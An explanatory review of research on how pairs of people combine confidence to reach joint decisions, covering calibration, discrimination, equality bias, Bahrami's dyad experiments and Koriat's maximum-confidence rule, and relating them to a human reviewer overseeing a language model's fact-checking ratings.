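# Confidence sharing and equality bias when a human overseer and an AI decide together

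## Deciding together: the basic terms

When two parties judge the same question and have to settle on one answer, the result depends on what each knows and how they combine it. Psychologists have studied this mostly in pairs of people, which they call dyads. The same problem now comes up in the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), where a person checks a model's output and may disagree with it.

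Suppose a language model, a system that produces text, checks a factual claim and rates it "accurate" with 80% confidence. A human reviewer, who can accept, correct or reject the rating, reads the same claim and thinks it is inaccurate. Whose answer should stand? People and an AI rater do this kind of task in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), where they mark AI-written sentences as accurate or inaccurate.

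Besides the model's 80% confidence, the reviewer needs to know how good the model is at claims of this kind and how far to trust the 80% on this particular claim. It also matters whether the reviewer and the model draw on the same evidence and so tend to be wrong on the same claims. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a physician who adds test results to an AI's recommendation without noticing that the recommendation already includes them.

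Whether the reviewer should yield to the model depends on how reliable the model's 80% is. Suppose the reviewer is 70% sure that the claim is inaccurate, accurate and inaccurate claims are equally common, and the two parties' evidence does not overlap. If both confidence figures are well calibrated, the model's 80% gives odds of 4 to 1 that the claim is accurate, and the reviewer's 70% gives odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying these gives odds of 12 to 7, or a probability of about 63%, so the reviewer should yield. But if the model is right on only 60% of the claims where it reports 80%, its odds fall to 3 to 2, the combined probability falls to about 39%, and the reviewer should hold out.

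### Sensitivity, confidence and weight

Sensitivity is how well someone tells the right answer from the wrong one. Dyad researchers usually measure it with a visual task: a patch of slightly higher contrast appears in the first or the second of two brief displays, and the observer picks the display. They then plot how often the observer answers "second" against the contrast difference $\Delta c$ between the displays. The result is an S-shaped curve, for which *Learning to Make Collective Decisions* uses the cumulative normal function $H$:

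$$P(\Delta c) = H\left(\frac{\Delta c + b}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $b$ is the observer's lean towards one of the two answers and $\sigma$ is the noise in the observer's judgement. The curve's steepest slope, $s = 1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, is the observer's sensitivity, so halving the noise doubles it. A dyad's joint answers trace a curve too. Dividing the dyad's slope by the better member's slope gives the collective benefit, and a value above 1 means that the pair beat its better member. (Fact-checking has no contrast dial to turn, and studies of AI review mostly report the plain share of right answers instead.)

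Confidence is someone's estimate of the probability that their answer is right. It applies to a single answer, unlike sensitivity, which describes a judge over many items. *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition* (Pescetelli, Rees and Bahrami, 2016) explains the difference by separating first-order decisions, which are about the world, from second-order decisions about how far to trust the first-order ones.

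*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) illustrates how sensitivity and confidence relate using two cricket umpires who disagree over whether a bowler's foot crossed the line. Each umpire has a noisy impression of where the foot landed. Sensitivity is the inverse of that noise. Confidence, in the paper's model, is the perceived distance from the line divided by the noise. So an umpire with poor eyesight can be rightly confident when the foot landed far over the line, and a sharp-eyed one can hesitate when it landed close to it.

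Weight is how strongly an opinion counts in the joint answer. For numerical estimates researchers can compute it directly. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, use the standard formula:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

A person who first estimates 40, hears 60 and settles on 45 has moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it. Yes-or-no answers can't be blended, so the weight shows in whose answer prevails when the person and the adviser disagree.

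Bang and Frith (2017), in *Making better decisions in groups*, recommend weighting each opinion by its reliability. For unbiased estimates with independent errors, the best weights are proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a judge's errors, so a judge with half the $\sigma$ of a partner should get four times the weight. People often fail to weight opinions this way. One such failure is equality bias, the habit of giving both opinions nearly equal weight despite a known difference in ability.

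### Calibration and discrimination

Li and Steyvers (2025) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that a model's overall accuracy is of limited help on a single item, because it doesn't show which answers are wrong. The confidence figure is meant to show this, and it can be good or bad in two separate ways.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. (Psychologists often call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity", which differs from the sensitivity defined above.) The usual measure of discrimination is the area under a curve (AUC). *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly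 chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

Two hypothetical models are each right on 70% of claims. One reports 70% confidence every time. The other reports 95% confidence when it is right and 90% when it is wrong.

| | Constant model | Overconfident model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Average stated confidence | 70% | 93.5% |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
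| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.245 |

The constant model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out errors because it is the same for the 30 wrong answers in every 100 as for the 70 right ones. The overconfident model would badly mislead a reviewer who took "90%" at face value, since every answer it gives at that confidence is wrong. But a reviewer who had learned this pattern could catch every error by flagging answers below 92%. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, describe how these failures affect the user, who misreads the number when calibration is poor and gets no information from it when there is no discrimination.

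The last row of the table is a warning about single scores. The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It rates the constant model as the better of the two. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, set out the decomposition that explains why:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{outcome variance} + \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution}$$

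Resolution is related to discrimination and measures how much the share of right answers varies between confidence levels. Both models have an outcome variance of 0.21. The constant model has no calibration error to add to that variance and no resolution to subtract from it. The overconfident model has a resolution of 0.21, the maximum possible, which is subtracted, but its calibration error adds 0.245.

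That error is easy to fix. A developer with a record of past answers can relabel "95%" as 100% and "90%" as 0%, which reduces the overconfident model's Brier score to zero. Relabelling can't do the same for the constant model, because all its answers carry the same label. Li and Steyvers make the general point that developers can often fix calibration after training with a simple rescaling, but usually have to change the model or its training to improve discrimination.

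Real models fall between these extremes because their confidence levels on right and wrong answers overlap. In Li and Steyvers's mathematical model, $d$ is the gap between average confidence on right and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. AUC then equals $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal function, so a gap of one standard deviation gives an AUC of about 0.76.

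Ability also limits discrimination. A judge who guesses on every item gets some right by luck but has no evidence for telling which ones. So when one model discriminates better than another, it may just be better at the task. To take ability out of the comparison, Fleming and Lau favour meta-d′, which expresses discrimination in the same units as task ability, d′. If the ratio meta-d′/d′ is 0.7, the confidence ratings use 70% of the evidence available for the answers. Servajean and Servajean want researchers to adopt the measure for language models. Meta-d′ is mainly useful for comparing judges, so a reviewer checking one model probably cares more about the plain AUC.

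### Three arrangements for reaching one answer

The oldest arrangement in this literature is free discussion between equals. In the dyad procedure that Bahrami and colleagues describe, both people first answer privately. If they disagree, they talk for as long as they like, using any strategy, and then one of them announces the joint answer. The announcer alternates from trial to trial, so neither person has standing authority over the final decision.

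In a different arrangement, a human receives advice and then makes the final decision. Decision researchers call the classic version the judge-advisor system, in which the judge answers, sees the advice, and may then revise the answer. The timing varies more with an AI adviser. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, distinguish designs that show the advice together with the problem, after the person's own answer, on request, or after a delay. Lin and colleagues (2026) write in *Annie, Are You Okay?* that most research on AI-assisted decisions looks at a single exchange in which the AI makes a prediction and the user accepts or overrides it. A chatbot that can answer objections and restate its position makes this arrangement somewhat more like a discussion.

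In confidence-based routing, the human and the AI don't exchange anything. The system accepts the AI's answer when its confidence is above a threshold and sends the remaining items to humans (some papers call this hybridization), so one party gets all the weight on each item. In the opening case, a threshold of 75% would let the "accurate" rating through without the reviewer seeing the claim, and a threshold of 85% would send the claim to the reviewer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes variants of this rule. One uses the answer of whichever party has the higher confidence, after correcting both for calibration. Another uses the human's answer only if the human's confidence is above one threshold and the AI's is below another. All of these rules depend on discrimination. The constant model, for example, has the same confidence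 in every answer, so no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

All three arrangements are meant to achieve complementarity, a combined result better than either the human or the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call this synergy and distinguish it from augmentation, which only requires beating the human alone. Augmentation is much easier to achieve, since a human who is less accurate than the model can do it by copying the model every time.

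*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to measure how much a human and an AI could gain by combining their answers. It defines "opportunity" as the share of items that the human gets right and the AI gets wrong, and "risk" as the share that the human gets wrong and the AI gets right. If the pair always chose the right answer when either of them had it, their accuracy would exceed that of the better party by the smaller of these two shares.

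Suppose the model is right on 80 claims out of 100 and the reviewer on 70, and that both are right on 62. They then disagree on 26 claims, with the model right on 18 of these and the reviewer on 8. Someone who always picked the right answer when the two disagreed would get 88 claims right. A reviewer who always insists on their own answer gets 70, one who always yields gets 80, and one who tosses a coin for each disagreement gets about 75. To get above 80, the reviewer has to overrule the model on more claims where it is wrong than where it is right, and confidence is the most obvious cue for telling these claims apart.

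### How an overseer differs from a dyad member

Members of a laboratory dyad commit to an answer before they learn what their partner thinks, but reviewers of AI output often do not. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) lists "AI-first", where the physician receives the case and the AI's prediction together, among the common set-ups in clinical research. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) notes that search summaries and workplace tools can work the same way. Without a reviewer's initial estimate, researchers cannot compute the weight of advice for that reviewer. More seriously, nobody, including the reviewer, knows what the reviewer would have concluded alone.

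Human-AI teams also differ from dyads in who has authority. Dyad members take turns announcing the decision, but a human made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. That human may be the weaker judge, and Jain and colleagues write about oversight that has to keep working even as AI systems surpass human experts. The weaker member of a dyad can sensibly defer to the stronger one on every item, but a human reviewer who always deferred to the AI would not be overseeing it.

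The theory that dyads benefit from sharing confidence assumes that people can read each other's confidence reliably, as *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* points out. When the partner is an AI model, the confidence figure depends on the method chosen to extract it. Xu and colleagues, for instance, either average the confidence the model states across repeated answers or measure how far those answers agree, and the two methods can give different numbers for the same claim. Steyvers and Kumar add that empathy and personal relationships affect how people take human advice and are usually absent when the adviser is an AI. Findings about human dyads that depend on politeness or shared responsibility may therefore not apply when one partner is an AI.

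For these reasons, dyad results can suggest what to look for in AI oversight but cannot replace direct evidence about it. Researchers need that evidence to answer three questions. Do human reviewers correct more of a model's answers than they make wrong? When a model states its confidence in words or numbers (verbalized confidence), do readers interpret it correctly? Can developers train a model to report its uncertainty in a form that a reviewer can act on?

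## How shared confidence lets two people beat the better one

Most earlier research on group decisions found that groups rarely do better than their best member. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) found that pairs of people often do better than their best member on a simple visual task. They also proposed a formula that predicts the size of the gain from the two members' sensitivities, and predicts a loss when one member is much less sensitive than the other.

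The task is the contrast judgement described above. Each display shows six striped patches in a ring for 85 milliseconds, and the amount of extra contrast varies from trial to trial. The partners first answer privately, then discuss their answers only if they disagree. In most versions of the experiment, they learn after each trial which display was right.

The partners see the patch too briefly to have much to argue about. They have no expert knowledge and cannot point at the patch once it has gone, so any gain has to come from telling each other what they saw and how sure they were.

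### Four models of what the partners share

Bahrami and colleagues compared four models of what the partners communicate to each other. Each model predicts the pair's joint sensitivity from the individual sensitivities $s_1$ and $s_2$.

| Model | What the partners use | Joint sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coin flip | Their choices only; chance settles disagreements | $(s_1+s_2)/2$ |
| Follow the better one | Their choices, and feedback on who is right more often | $\max(s_1,s_2)$ |
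| Confidence sharing | Their choices, and how sure each is on this trial | $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Direct signal sharing | What each one saw, and how noisy each one's vision is | $\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}$ |

A pair that flips a coin to choose between its members' answers performs at their average, and a pair that follows its better member can only equal that member. Only the two sharing models let a pair beat its better member. Migdał, Raczaszek-Leonardi and colleagues (2011) derive the formulas for all four models and extend them to larger groups in *Information-sharing and aggregation models for interacting minds*.

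Let $c$ be the contrast difference, positive when the target is in the second display. Observer 1 perceives $x_1$, which scatters around $c$ with standard deviation $\sigma_1$, and answers "second" when $x_1$ is above zero. Observer 2 does the same with $x_2$ and $\sigma_2$, and the two observers' noise is independent. Sensitivity is $s = 1/\sigma$. (The slope of the curve has an extra factor of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which cancels out of every comparison here.)

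Under direct signal sharing, each partner passes on both $x$ and $\sigma$. The best estimate of $c$ weights each impression by $1/\sigma^2$:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{x_1/\sigma_1^2 + x_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

This estimate has a variance of $1/(s_1^2+s_2^2)$. Sensitivity is one over the standard deviation, so the pair's sensitivity is $\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}$. This is higher than either member's sensitivity, however weak the partner is.

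Under confidence sharing, each partner passes on only the ratio $z = x/\sigma$, the perceived difference measured in units of that person's own noise. The sign of $z$ gives the choice and its size gives the confidence. The partners add their two values and answer "second" if the sum is positive. Each $z$ scatters around $c \cdot s$ with a standard deviation of 1, so the sum scatters around $c(s_1+s_2)$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal function, this gives

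$$P(\text{"second"}) = \Phi\left(c \cdot \frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

and the pair's sensitivity is $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt{2}$. When two people disagree, the sum has the sign of whichever $z$ is larger in size. For a pair, then, adding the $z$ values means following whoever is more confident on that trial.

If observer 1 is the stronger, the pair does better than observer 1 alone when

$$\frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt{2}} > s_1, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \frac{s_2}{s_1} > \sqrt{2}-1 \approx 0.41$$

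So confidence sharing helps only if the weaker partner has more than about 41% of the stronger partner's sensitivity. Dividing by $\sigma$ scales both partners' values to have the same amount of noise, but the weaker partner's $z$ contains less signal. A partner below the threshold wins too many disagreements because of noise.

The confidence-sharing pair doesn't know its members' sensitivities, $s_1$ and $s_2$. Migdał and colleagues show that, since $x/\sigma^2$ equals $s \cdot z$, the best rule is to answer "second" when $s_1z_1 + s_2z_2$ is positive. A pair that exchanged only $z$ but knew each member's sensitivity from experience could therefore match direct signal sharing exactly.

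Suppose the stronger partner alone is right 90% of the time at a given contrast difference. The table gives the pair's accuracy at that contrast difference for weaker partners of different sensitivity.

| Weaker partner's sensitivity, relative to the stronger | Weaker partner alone | Coin flip | Equal addition of $z$ | Best weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
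| 0.7 | 81.5% | 85.8% | 93.8% | 94.1% |
| 0.41 | 70.2% | 80.1% | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| 0.3 | 65.0% | 77.5% | 88.1% | 91.0% |

In the bottom row, the stronger partner is right 90% of the time, so $c \cdot s_1 = 1.28$. The weaker partner's value is 0.3 times that, or 0.38, which corresponds to being right 65% of the time. Adding the $z$ values equally gives $(1.28+0.38)/\sqrt{2} = 1.18$, or about 88%, and the best weighting gives $\sqrt{1.28^2+0.38^2} = 1.34$, or about 91%. Compared with the stronger partner alone, adding a partner this weak raises accuracy by one percentage point at best, and lowers it by two if both opinions get equal weight. When the partners are fairly close in ability, the weighting hardly matters.

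The best weighting sets the upper limit on a pair's performance only in tasks like the contrast task, where neither partner can prove an answer. Migdał and colleagues also consider problems where a person either knows the answer and can prove it to the partner, or knows that they are guessing. The pair then needs only one partner to know the answer, and the joint sensitivity rises to $s_1+s_2$. The partner with 90% accuracy would know the answer on 80% of the items, and the partner with 65% accuracy would know it on 30%. At least one of them would know it on 86%, and with lucky guesses on the rest the pair would get 93% right. Some fact-checking is like this, because a person who finds the decisive document can show it to the partner.

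### The four experiments

In the first experiment, 15 pairs saw identical displays, and in every pair the weaker member had more than half of the stronger member's sensitivity. The pairs' joint answers were more sensitive than the better member's (t(14) = 5.24, p < 0.001). This rules out the models in which pairs flip a coin or follow the better member. The two sharing models predict almost the same result for partners this similar, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

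To separate them, the researchers needed partners of unequal sensitivity, so in the second experiment, with 11 pairs, they secretly added visual noise to one member's display, to both, or to neither, at random from trial to trial. When both members had the same amount of noise, the pairs again beat their better member (t(10) = 2.50, p = 0.03 with noise; t(10) = 3.38, p = 0.007 without). When only one had noise, the gain disappeared (t(21) = 0.68, p = 0.54), and the pairs performed well below the level predicted by direct signal sharing (t(21) = 4.52, p < 0.001). In most of the data points where the weaker member had under 40% of the stronger member's sensitivity, the pair did worse than its better member.

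The confidence-sharing formula also predicts a straight line. Dividing it by the stronger member's sensitivity gives a collective benefit of 0.71 plus 0.71 times the ratio of the two sensitivities. The fitted line had an intercept of 0.74 and a slope of 0.60. The intercept is the more telling figure, because coin flipping also predicts a rising line, but one that starts at 0.5. (Each pair supplied four of the 44 points, so they aren't independent and the fit is less certain than its p-value suggests.)

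The other two experiments each removed one part of the procedure. In the third, 14 pairs could see each other's choices but could not communicate anything else. When they disagreed, the computer picked one member at random to make the decision, and both then learned the right answer. These pairs did no better than their better member (t(13) = 0.18, p = 0.85) and clearly worse than confidence sharing predicts (t(13) = 5.91, p < 0.0001). So seeing each other's choices and learning the outcomes was not enough for pairs to beat their better member. In the fourth, 11 pairs talked as usual but never learned the right answer, and they still beat their better member (t(10) = 2.68, p = 0.022).

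The last result is probably the most useful when nobody can check the answers. The result holds in the model because $z$ describes the current trial, so a partner can report it without ever finding out who was right.

The samples are small, and when Bahrami and colleagues revisited the data in 2012, they described the participants as men who already knew their partners. The evidence is strong that pairs were not settling disagreements by coin flip or following their better member. The evidence for confidence sharing rests partly on finding no difference between the pairs and the confidence-sharing model, and a sample of 11 to 15 pairs could easily miss a modest difference. The 2010 paper also leaves open the possibility that pairs exchanged signal and noise separately but used them badly, although no pair was heard doing so.

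### What a calibrated probability conveys

The confidence in these formulas is $z$, which is not a probability. A person or machine that states "80%" may convey more than $z$, and how much more depends on whether all items are equally hard.

Suppose they are. The contrast difference is then always the same size, $d$, and only its direction is unknown. By Bayes' rule, an observer's calibrated log-odds for "second" are

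$$\log\frac{P(\text{second})}{P(\text{first})} = \frac{2d\,x}{\sigma^2} = 2d \cdot s z$$

Each person's log-odds already include their sensitivity, so adding the two with equal weight gives $2d(s_1z_1+s_2z_2)$, which is the best rule. In the example above, partners who are right 90% and 65% of the time would reach 91% this way, without knowing each other's past performance. The weaker partner doesn't lower the pair's accuracy because a calibrated person who is right 65% of the time has an average confidence of 65% and is rarely more confident than a good partner.

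Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2020), in *Group Decisions Based on Confidence Weighted Majority Voting*, built an experiment that meets these conditions. A computer generated sequences of red and blue disks from either a fair coin or a coin that came up red 60% of the time, and participants had to say which coin it was. Someone who sees red, red, blue, red, red should be 62% sure of the biased coin. Two people who each saw such a sequence can add their log-odds to get 73%, the same confidence one person should have after seeing all ten disks. In the experiment, seven groups of three students saw different sequences from the same coin and then discussed their answer. Their decisions were about as accurate as those the researchers computed by adding the members' log-odds, and more accurate than a simple majority vote, though the groups weighted their members' votes somewhat more equally than the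 formula does.

Adding log-odds is correct when the judgements are independent once the true answer is fixed. Meyen and colleagues give the example of several radiologists reading the same x-ray, whose judgements are not independent because the quality of the image affects all of them. Judgements in the contrast task are not independent either, because a large difference is easy for both partners to see and a small one is hard for both.

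Suppose that contrast differences of every size are equally common. An observer's calibrated probability for "second" then becomes $\Phi(z)$, which no longer includes sensitivity. An "80%" can come from a sensitive observer who clearly saw a small difference or from a less sensitive one who dimly saw what looked like a large difference, and the listener can't tell which from the number.

The difference can reverse the right decision. Let the sharp-eyed partner say "first" with 80% confidence and the weak-eyed partner, with 0.3 of the sensitivity, say "second" with 85%. Both are perfectly calibrated. Adding log-odds favours "second", with a probability of 59%. The correct calculation uses $z_1 = -0.84$ and $z_2 = 1.04$:

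$$P(\text{second}) = \Phi\left(\frac{s_1z_1+s_2z_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{-0.84 + 0.3 \times 1.04}{\sqrt{1+0.3^2}}\right) \approx 0.31$$

The pair should answer "first", the choice of the sharp-eyed partner, even though that partner is less sure. If there had been a difference large enough for the weak-eyed partner to see, the sharp-eyed partner would almost certainly have seen it too. To work this out, the pair needs each member's track record as well as the two confidence figures.

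The reviewer and the language model who disagreed about a factual claim, at 70% and 80%, are in a similar position. Multiplying their odds was right only if their judgements were independent. Some claims are harder for everyone, so the reviewer may need to consider both the model's track record and their own when interpreting even a perfectly calibrated 80%. This is inferred from the mathematics, and no dyad experiment has tested it with an AI.

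Having the record is also no guarantee that people use it. In their 2012 follow-up, Bahrami and colleagues added the noise to the same member of each pair on every trial and gave feedback throughout, so the gap in ability was plain to see. The 15 pairs who talked did significantly worse than their better member (t(14) = −2.34, p = 0.03), about as badly as equal addition of $z$ predicts. (Pairs who exchanged confidence ratings on a scale instead of talking avoided the loss.)

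### The gain without any interaction

In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) tested whether the partners need to meet. He had people do the contrast task alone and rate their confidence on each trial, then put all the ratings on a common scale. He matched 38 participants by accuracy into 19 "virtual" pairs and, for each trial, took the more confident member's answer.

This maximum-confidence rule was right on 69.88% of trials, compared with 67.82% for the better member of each pair, and it beat the better member in 18 of the 19 pairs. Adding a third person to each pair raised accuracy to 71.88%. The rule also worked for general knowledge. When Koriat asked 60 students which of two European countries was larger in area, the more confident answers were right 81.44% of the time, compared with 78.44% for the better member.

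This result mostly supports Bahrami and colleagues' explanation, even though it looks like a refutation. Under the confidence-sharing model, a pair who disagree should follow the more confident person. Koriat showed that they don't need to talk to do this, because a computer can pass confidence from one person to the other. The third experiment of 2010 showed that pairs still need that information in some form.

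Koriat matched the members of each pair for accuracy, so he could not see how the rule performs with unequal partners. Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014), in *Does interaction matter?*, applied it to 29 real pairs whose members were not matched for accuracy. The rule beat the better member only when the weaker one had more than about 60% of the better one's sensitivity. This threshold is higher than the theoretical 41%, probably because people's confidence ratings only approximate $z$. When the weaker member had more than 80% of the better one's sensitivity, the rule did as well as the pair's own joint decisions, but the joint decisions were better when the members were less similar.

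Bang and colleagues also found that the more a member's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, relative to the partner's, the more often the interacting pair followed that member. This accounted for about 30% of the variation between pairs. The interacting pairs therefore seem to have added something by learning whose confidence to believe. They had feedback on every trial, and the result might not hold without it.

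In the same study, rescaling both members' confidence ratings to a common scale helped when the members were similar in ability, because it removed differences in how they used the scale. It hurt slightly when their abilities differed, because part of the gap in their average confidence reflected a real difference in how often they were right.

People's choices alone can't show which rule they use to combine their confidence when they decide together. Pescetelli and colleagues tested four rules, including averaging, following the more confident person and a capped form of adding. All four accounted equally well for pairs' choices, and all produced a gain over the better member. They differed only in the confidence they predicted for the pair afterwards, and the capped sum came closest to pairs' actual confidence.

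Koriat's more serious objection concerns questions that mislead most people. He argues that confidence tracks how popular an answer is, and that it tracks the truth only because the popular answer is usually right. In his account, a person samples a handful of cues from a pool that most people share, and feels confident when the cues agree. If most of the shared cues point to the wrong answer, the people who get the question wrong will be surer than those who get it right. He suggests that when two people are asked whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong.

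To test this, he reanalysed experiments in which people judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, with some pairs chosen to fool most people. On items that most people got right, the maximum-confidence rule was right 85.87% of the time, against 82.48% for the better member. On items that most people got wrong, the rule was right 19.87% of the time, against 26.60% for the better member, and following the *less* confident person would have been right 31.89% of the time. *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* reports the same reversal across a wide range of domains.

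How much this matters depends on how common such items are. Of the 40 line items, 8 misled most people. Weighted by the number of each kind of item, the rule scored about 71.4% overall and the better member 70.3%, so the rule still helped a little. Of the 40 shape items, 16 misled most people, and the rule scored 61.0% to the better member's 61.3%. Someone who can't tell which items are misleading should therefore follow confidence only in domains where most items are not. *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* calls misleading cases "wicked" and the others "kind". Koriat expected real conversations to go wrong on misleading items in the same way, but his pairs never spoke, so his data can't show whether discussing their reasons would have corrected some of the errors.

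Choosing the more confident answer also helps more when the two answers are independent. Koriat had 50 people judge the same lines and shapes twice, a week apart, and selected the answer each person was more confident in. On items that most people got right, the more confident answer was 2.68 percentage points more accurate than the less confident one. When the two answers came from different people, the difference was 6.62 points. A person's two answers were strongly correlated (0.63), while two partners' answers were almost uncorrelated (0.02).

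### Interaction in a network model, and replications

A recent computer model provides evidence that interaction itself contributes to a pair's performance. Bruna, Dale and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Benefits and Efficiency in Coupled Echo State Networks*, trained pairs of small recurrent neural networks to recognise which of nine speakers had pronounced a vowel. In one condition, each network processed the recording alone and the researchers summed the two outputs at the end. In the other, each network received the average of both outputs as feedback at every step, so the two influenced each other as they processed the recording.

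The coupled pairs gained more than the uncoupled pairs. They matched their better member when the weaker network was about 0.55 times as accurate as the stronger, while the uncoupled pairs needed a ratio of 0.79. Bruna and colleagues put the ratio for human pairs at about 0.42 and conclude that the human gain depends on interaction during the decision.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The coupling helped mainly because the networks were unstable. Without it, their outputs drifted further and further from the target, and averaging limited the drift. In networks trained to be more stable, pooling did not reduce the drift, and it improved accuracy less. The uncoupled pairs may therefore have done badly because a runaway output is a poor measure of confidence, not because they lacked interaction. The comparison with people is also loose, since the network ratios are of accuracy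 on a nine-way choice and the human ratio is of slopes. Koriat's human participants also beat the better member without any contact. The model shows that interaction can help decision-makers who are prone to runaway errors, but it is unknown whether people in the contrast task are prone to them.

According to Bruna and colleagues, Hsieh and colleagues replicated the basic gain in a similar visual task in 2020, and the pairs also gave correct answers faster than two independent deciders would.

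Smell is a harder test, because people find odours difficult to put into words. Yavuz, Sayahpour and colleagues (2025), in *Human pairs show collective benefit in olfactory perception despite individual differences*, tested 20 pairs with a standard clinical kit of scented pens. The pairs picked out the pen that smelled different and named odours from a list. For each item, each person answered privately, then the two discussed it and gave a joint answer, without feedback.

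Overall, the pairs did not beat their better member on either task (p = 0.21 for telling odours apart, p = 1.00 for naming them). They did beat the average of their two members on both (p < 0.001 and p = 0.006), which rules out that they settled disagreements by coin flip. When exactly one partner was right, the pair chose the right answer 72% of the time when telling odours apart and 64% when naming them.

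Yavuz and colleagues nevertheless conclude that pairs with matched abilities gain, because the benefit rose with the similarity of the two members' abilities. The evidence for this is uneven. With ability scores from the day of the joint test, similarity predicted the benefit for naming odours (p = 0.005) and marginally for telling them apart (p = 0.078). But benefit and similarity are both ratios with the better member's score as the denominator, so when that member scores high by luck, both fall, which by itself creates a correlation. Scores from the participants' first visit, some 40 days earlier, avoid this problem. With these scores, similarity predicted the benefit for telling odours apart (p = 0.018) but not for naming them (p = 0.71).

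## Equality bias and confidence matching between people

A pair whose members differ widely in ability can still gain from working together if it gives the better member's opinion enough extra weight. In *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015) compared the weight people gave a partner's opinion with the weight that would have made the joint answers most accurate. People gave the two opinions nearly equal weight, whether or not the members were equally good. Bang's doctoral thesis, *On Confidence in Individual and Group Decision-Making* (2015), reports the same experiments with full statistics.

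### How the researchers measured weight

The two people did the contrast task in a dark room, with a screen between them, and could not talk. Each privately moved a marker along a line, left to choose the first display or right to choose the second. The marker's distance from the middle, from one to five steps, showed how confident the person was. The computer then showed both responses to both people. If they disagreed, it picked one of them at random to decide for the pair. That person could use only the two responses and past results. Both then learned who had been right. Each pair did this 256 times.

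Since a single person makes each joint decision, the researchers could estimate how much that person listens to the partner. They assumed that the person works out

$$DV = p_s r_s + \gamma\, p_o r_o$$

and answers "second" if the total is positive. Here $r_s$ and $r_o$ are the person's own marker position and the partner's, from −5 to 5. The terms $p_s$ and $p_o$ are running estimates of how often each of them is right, which start at 50% and change after every result. The weight on the partner's opinion is $\gamma$.

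Suppose the person deciding has been right on 65% of trials and the partner on 75%. The person says "first" with a confidence of 3, and the partner says "second" with a confidence of 2. The total is then −1.95 + 1.5$\gamma$. With $\gamma$ at 1 the person sticks with "first", and it takes a $\gamma$ above 1.3 to switch. (A $\gamma$ of 1 isn't exactly equal weight, because $p_o$ is already a little higher than $p_s$. But it gives the partner only 15% more weight per step of confidence, which is close to equal.)

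For each person, the researchers fitted one $\gamma$ to the person's decisions and found another that would have made those decisions most accurate. Someone whose fitted $\gamma$ is below the most accurate one listens to the partner too little. With the fitted values, the formula reproduced 83% of the joint decisions in the first experiment.

### Both members err, in opposite directions

The first experiment had 47 pairs of male students, with 30 people from Denmark, 30 from Iran and 34 from China. When they had to settle a disagreement, the better members followed their partner 41% of the time and the weaker members 50% of the time.

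According to Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015), which carried the university's press release, the better member was right about 70% of the time and so should have followed the partner on 30% of disagreements. That reasoning is a bit loose, because someone who knew only the 70% figure should never follow the partner. Following on a random 30% of disagreements would reduce accuracy from 70% to 58%. Following a weaker partner sometimes makes sense only because confidence helps indicate when the partner is right. The best-$\gamma$ calculation, which does use confidence, also implies that the better members should have followed their partner less often than they did, and the weaker members more often (p < 0.001 for both).

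Three further experiments each removed a possible reason for the equality bias. In one, the screen showed both people a running score of how often each had been right. In another, the researchers measured everyone's sensitivity in a solo session and then secretly added visual noise to the weaker member's displays. In the third, people bet between 20p and £1 on their own answers and on the joint answer. The table gives the average gap between the fitted and the best weight as an effect size in standard deviations, calculated from the t-values in Bang's thesis.

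| Experiment | Pairs | Weaker member listens too little | Better member listens too much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic task (Denmark, Iran, China) | 47 | 0.84 (p < 0.001) | 0.33 (p = 0.028) |
| Running score (Iran) | 11 | 1.41 (p < 0.001) | 1.12 (p = 0.004) |
| Added noise (Denmark, Iran) | 23 | 0.70 (p = 0.003) | 0.44 (p = 0.039) |
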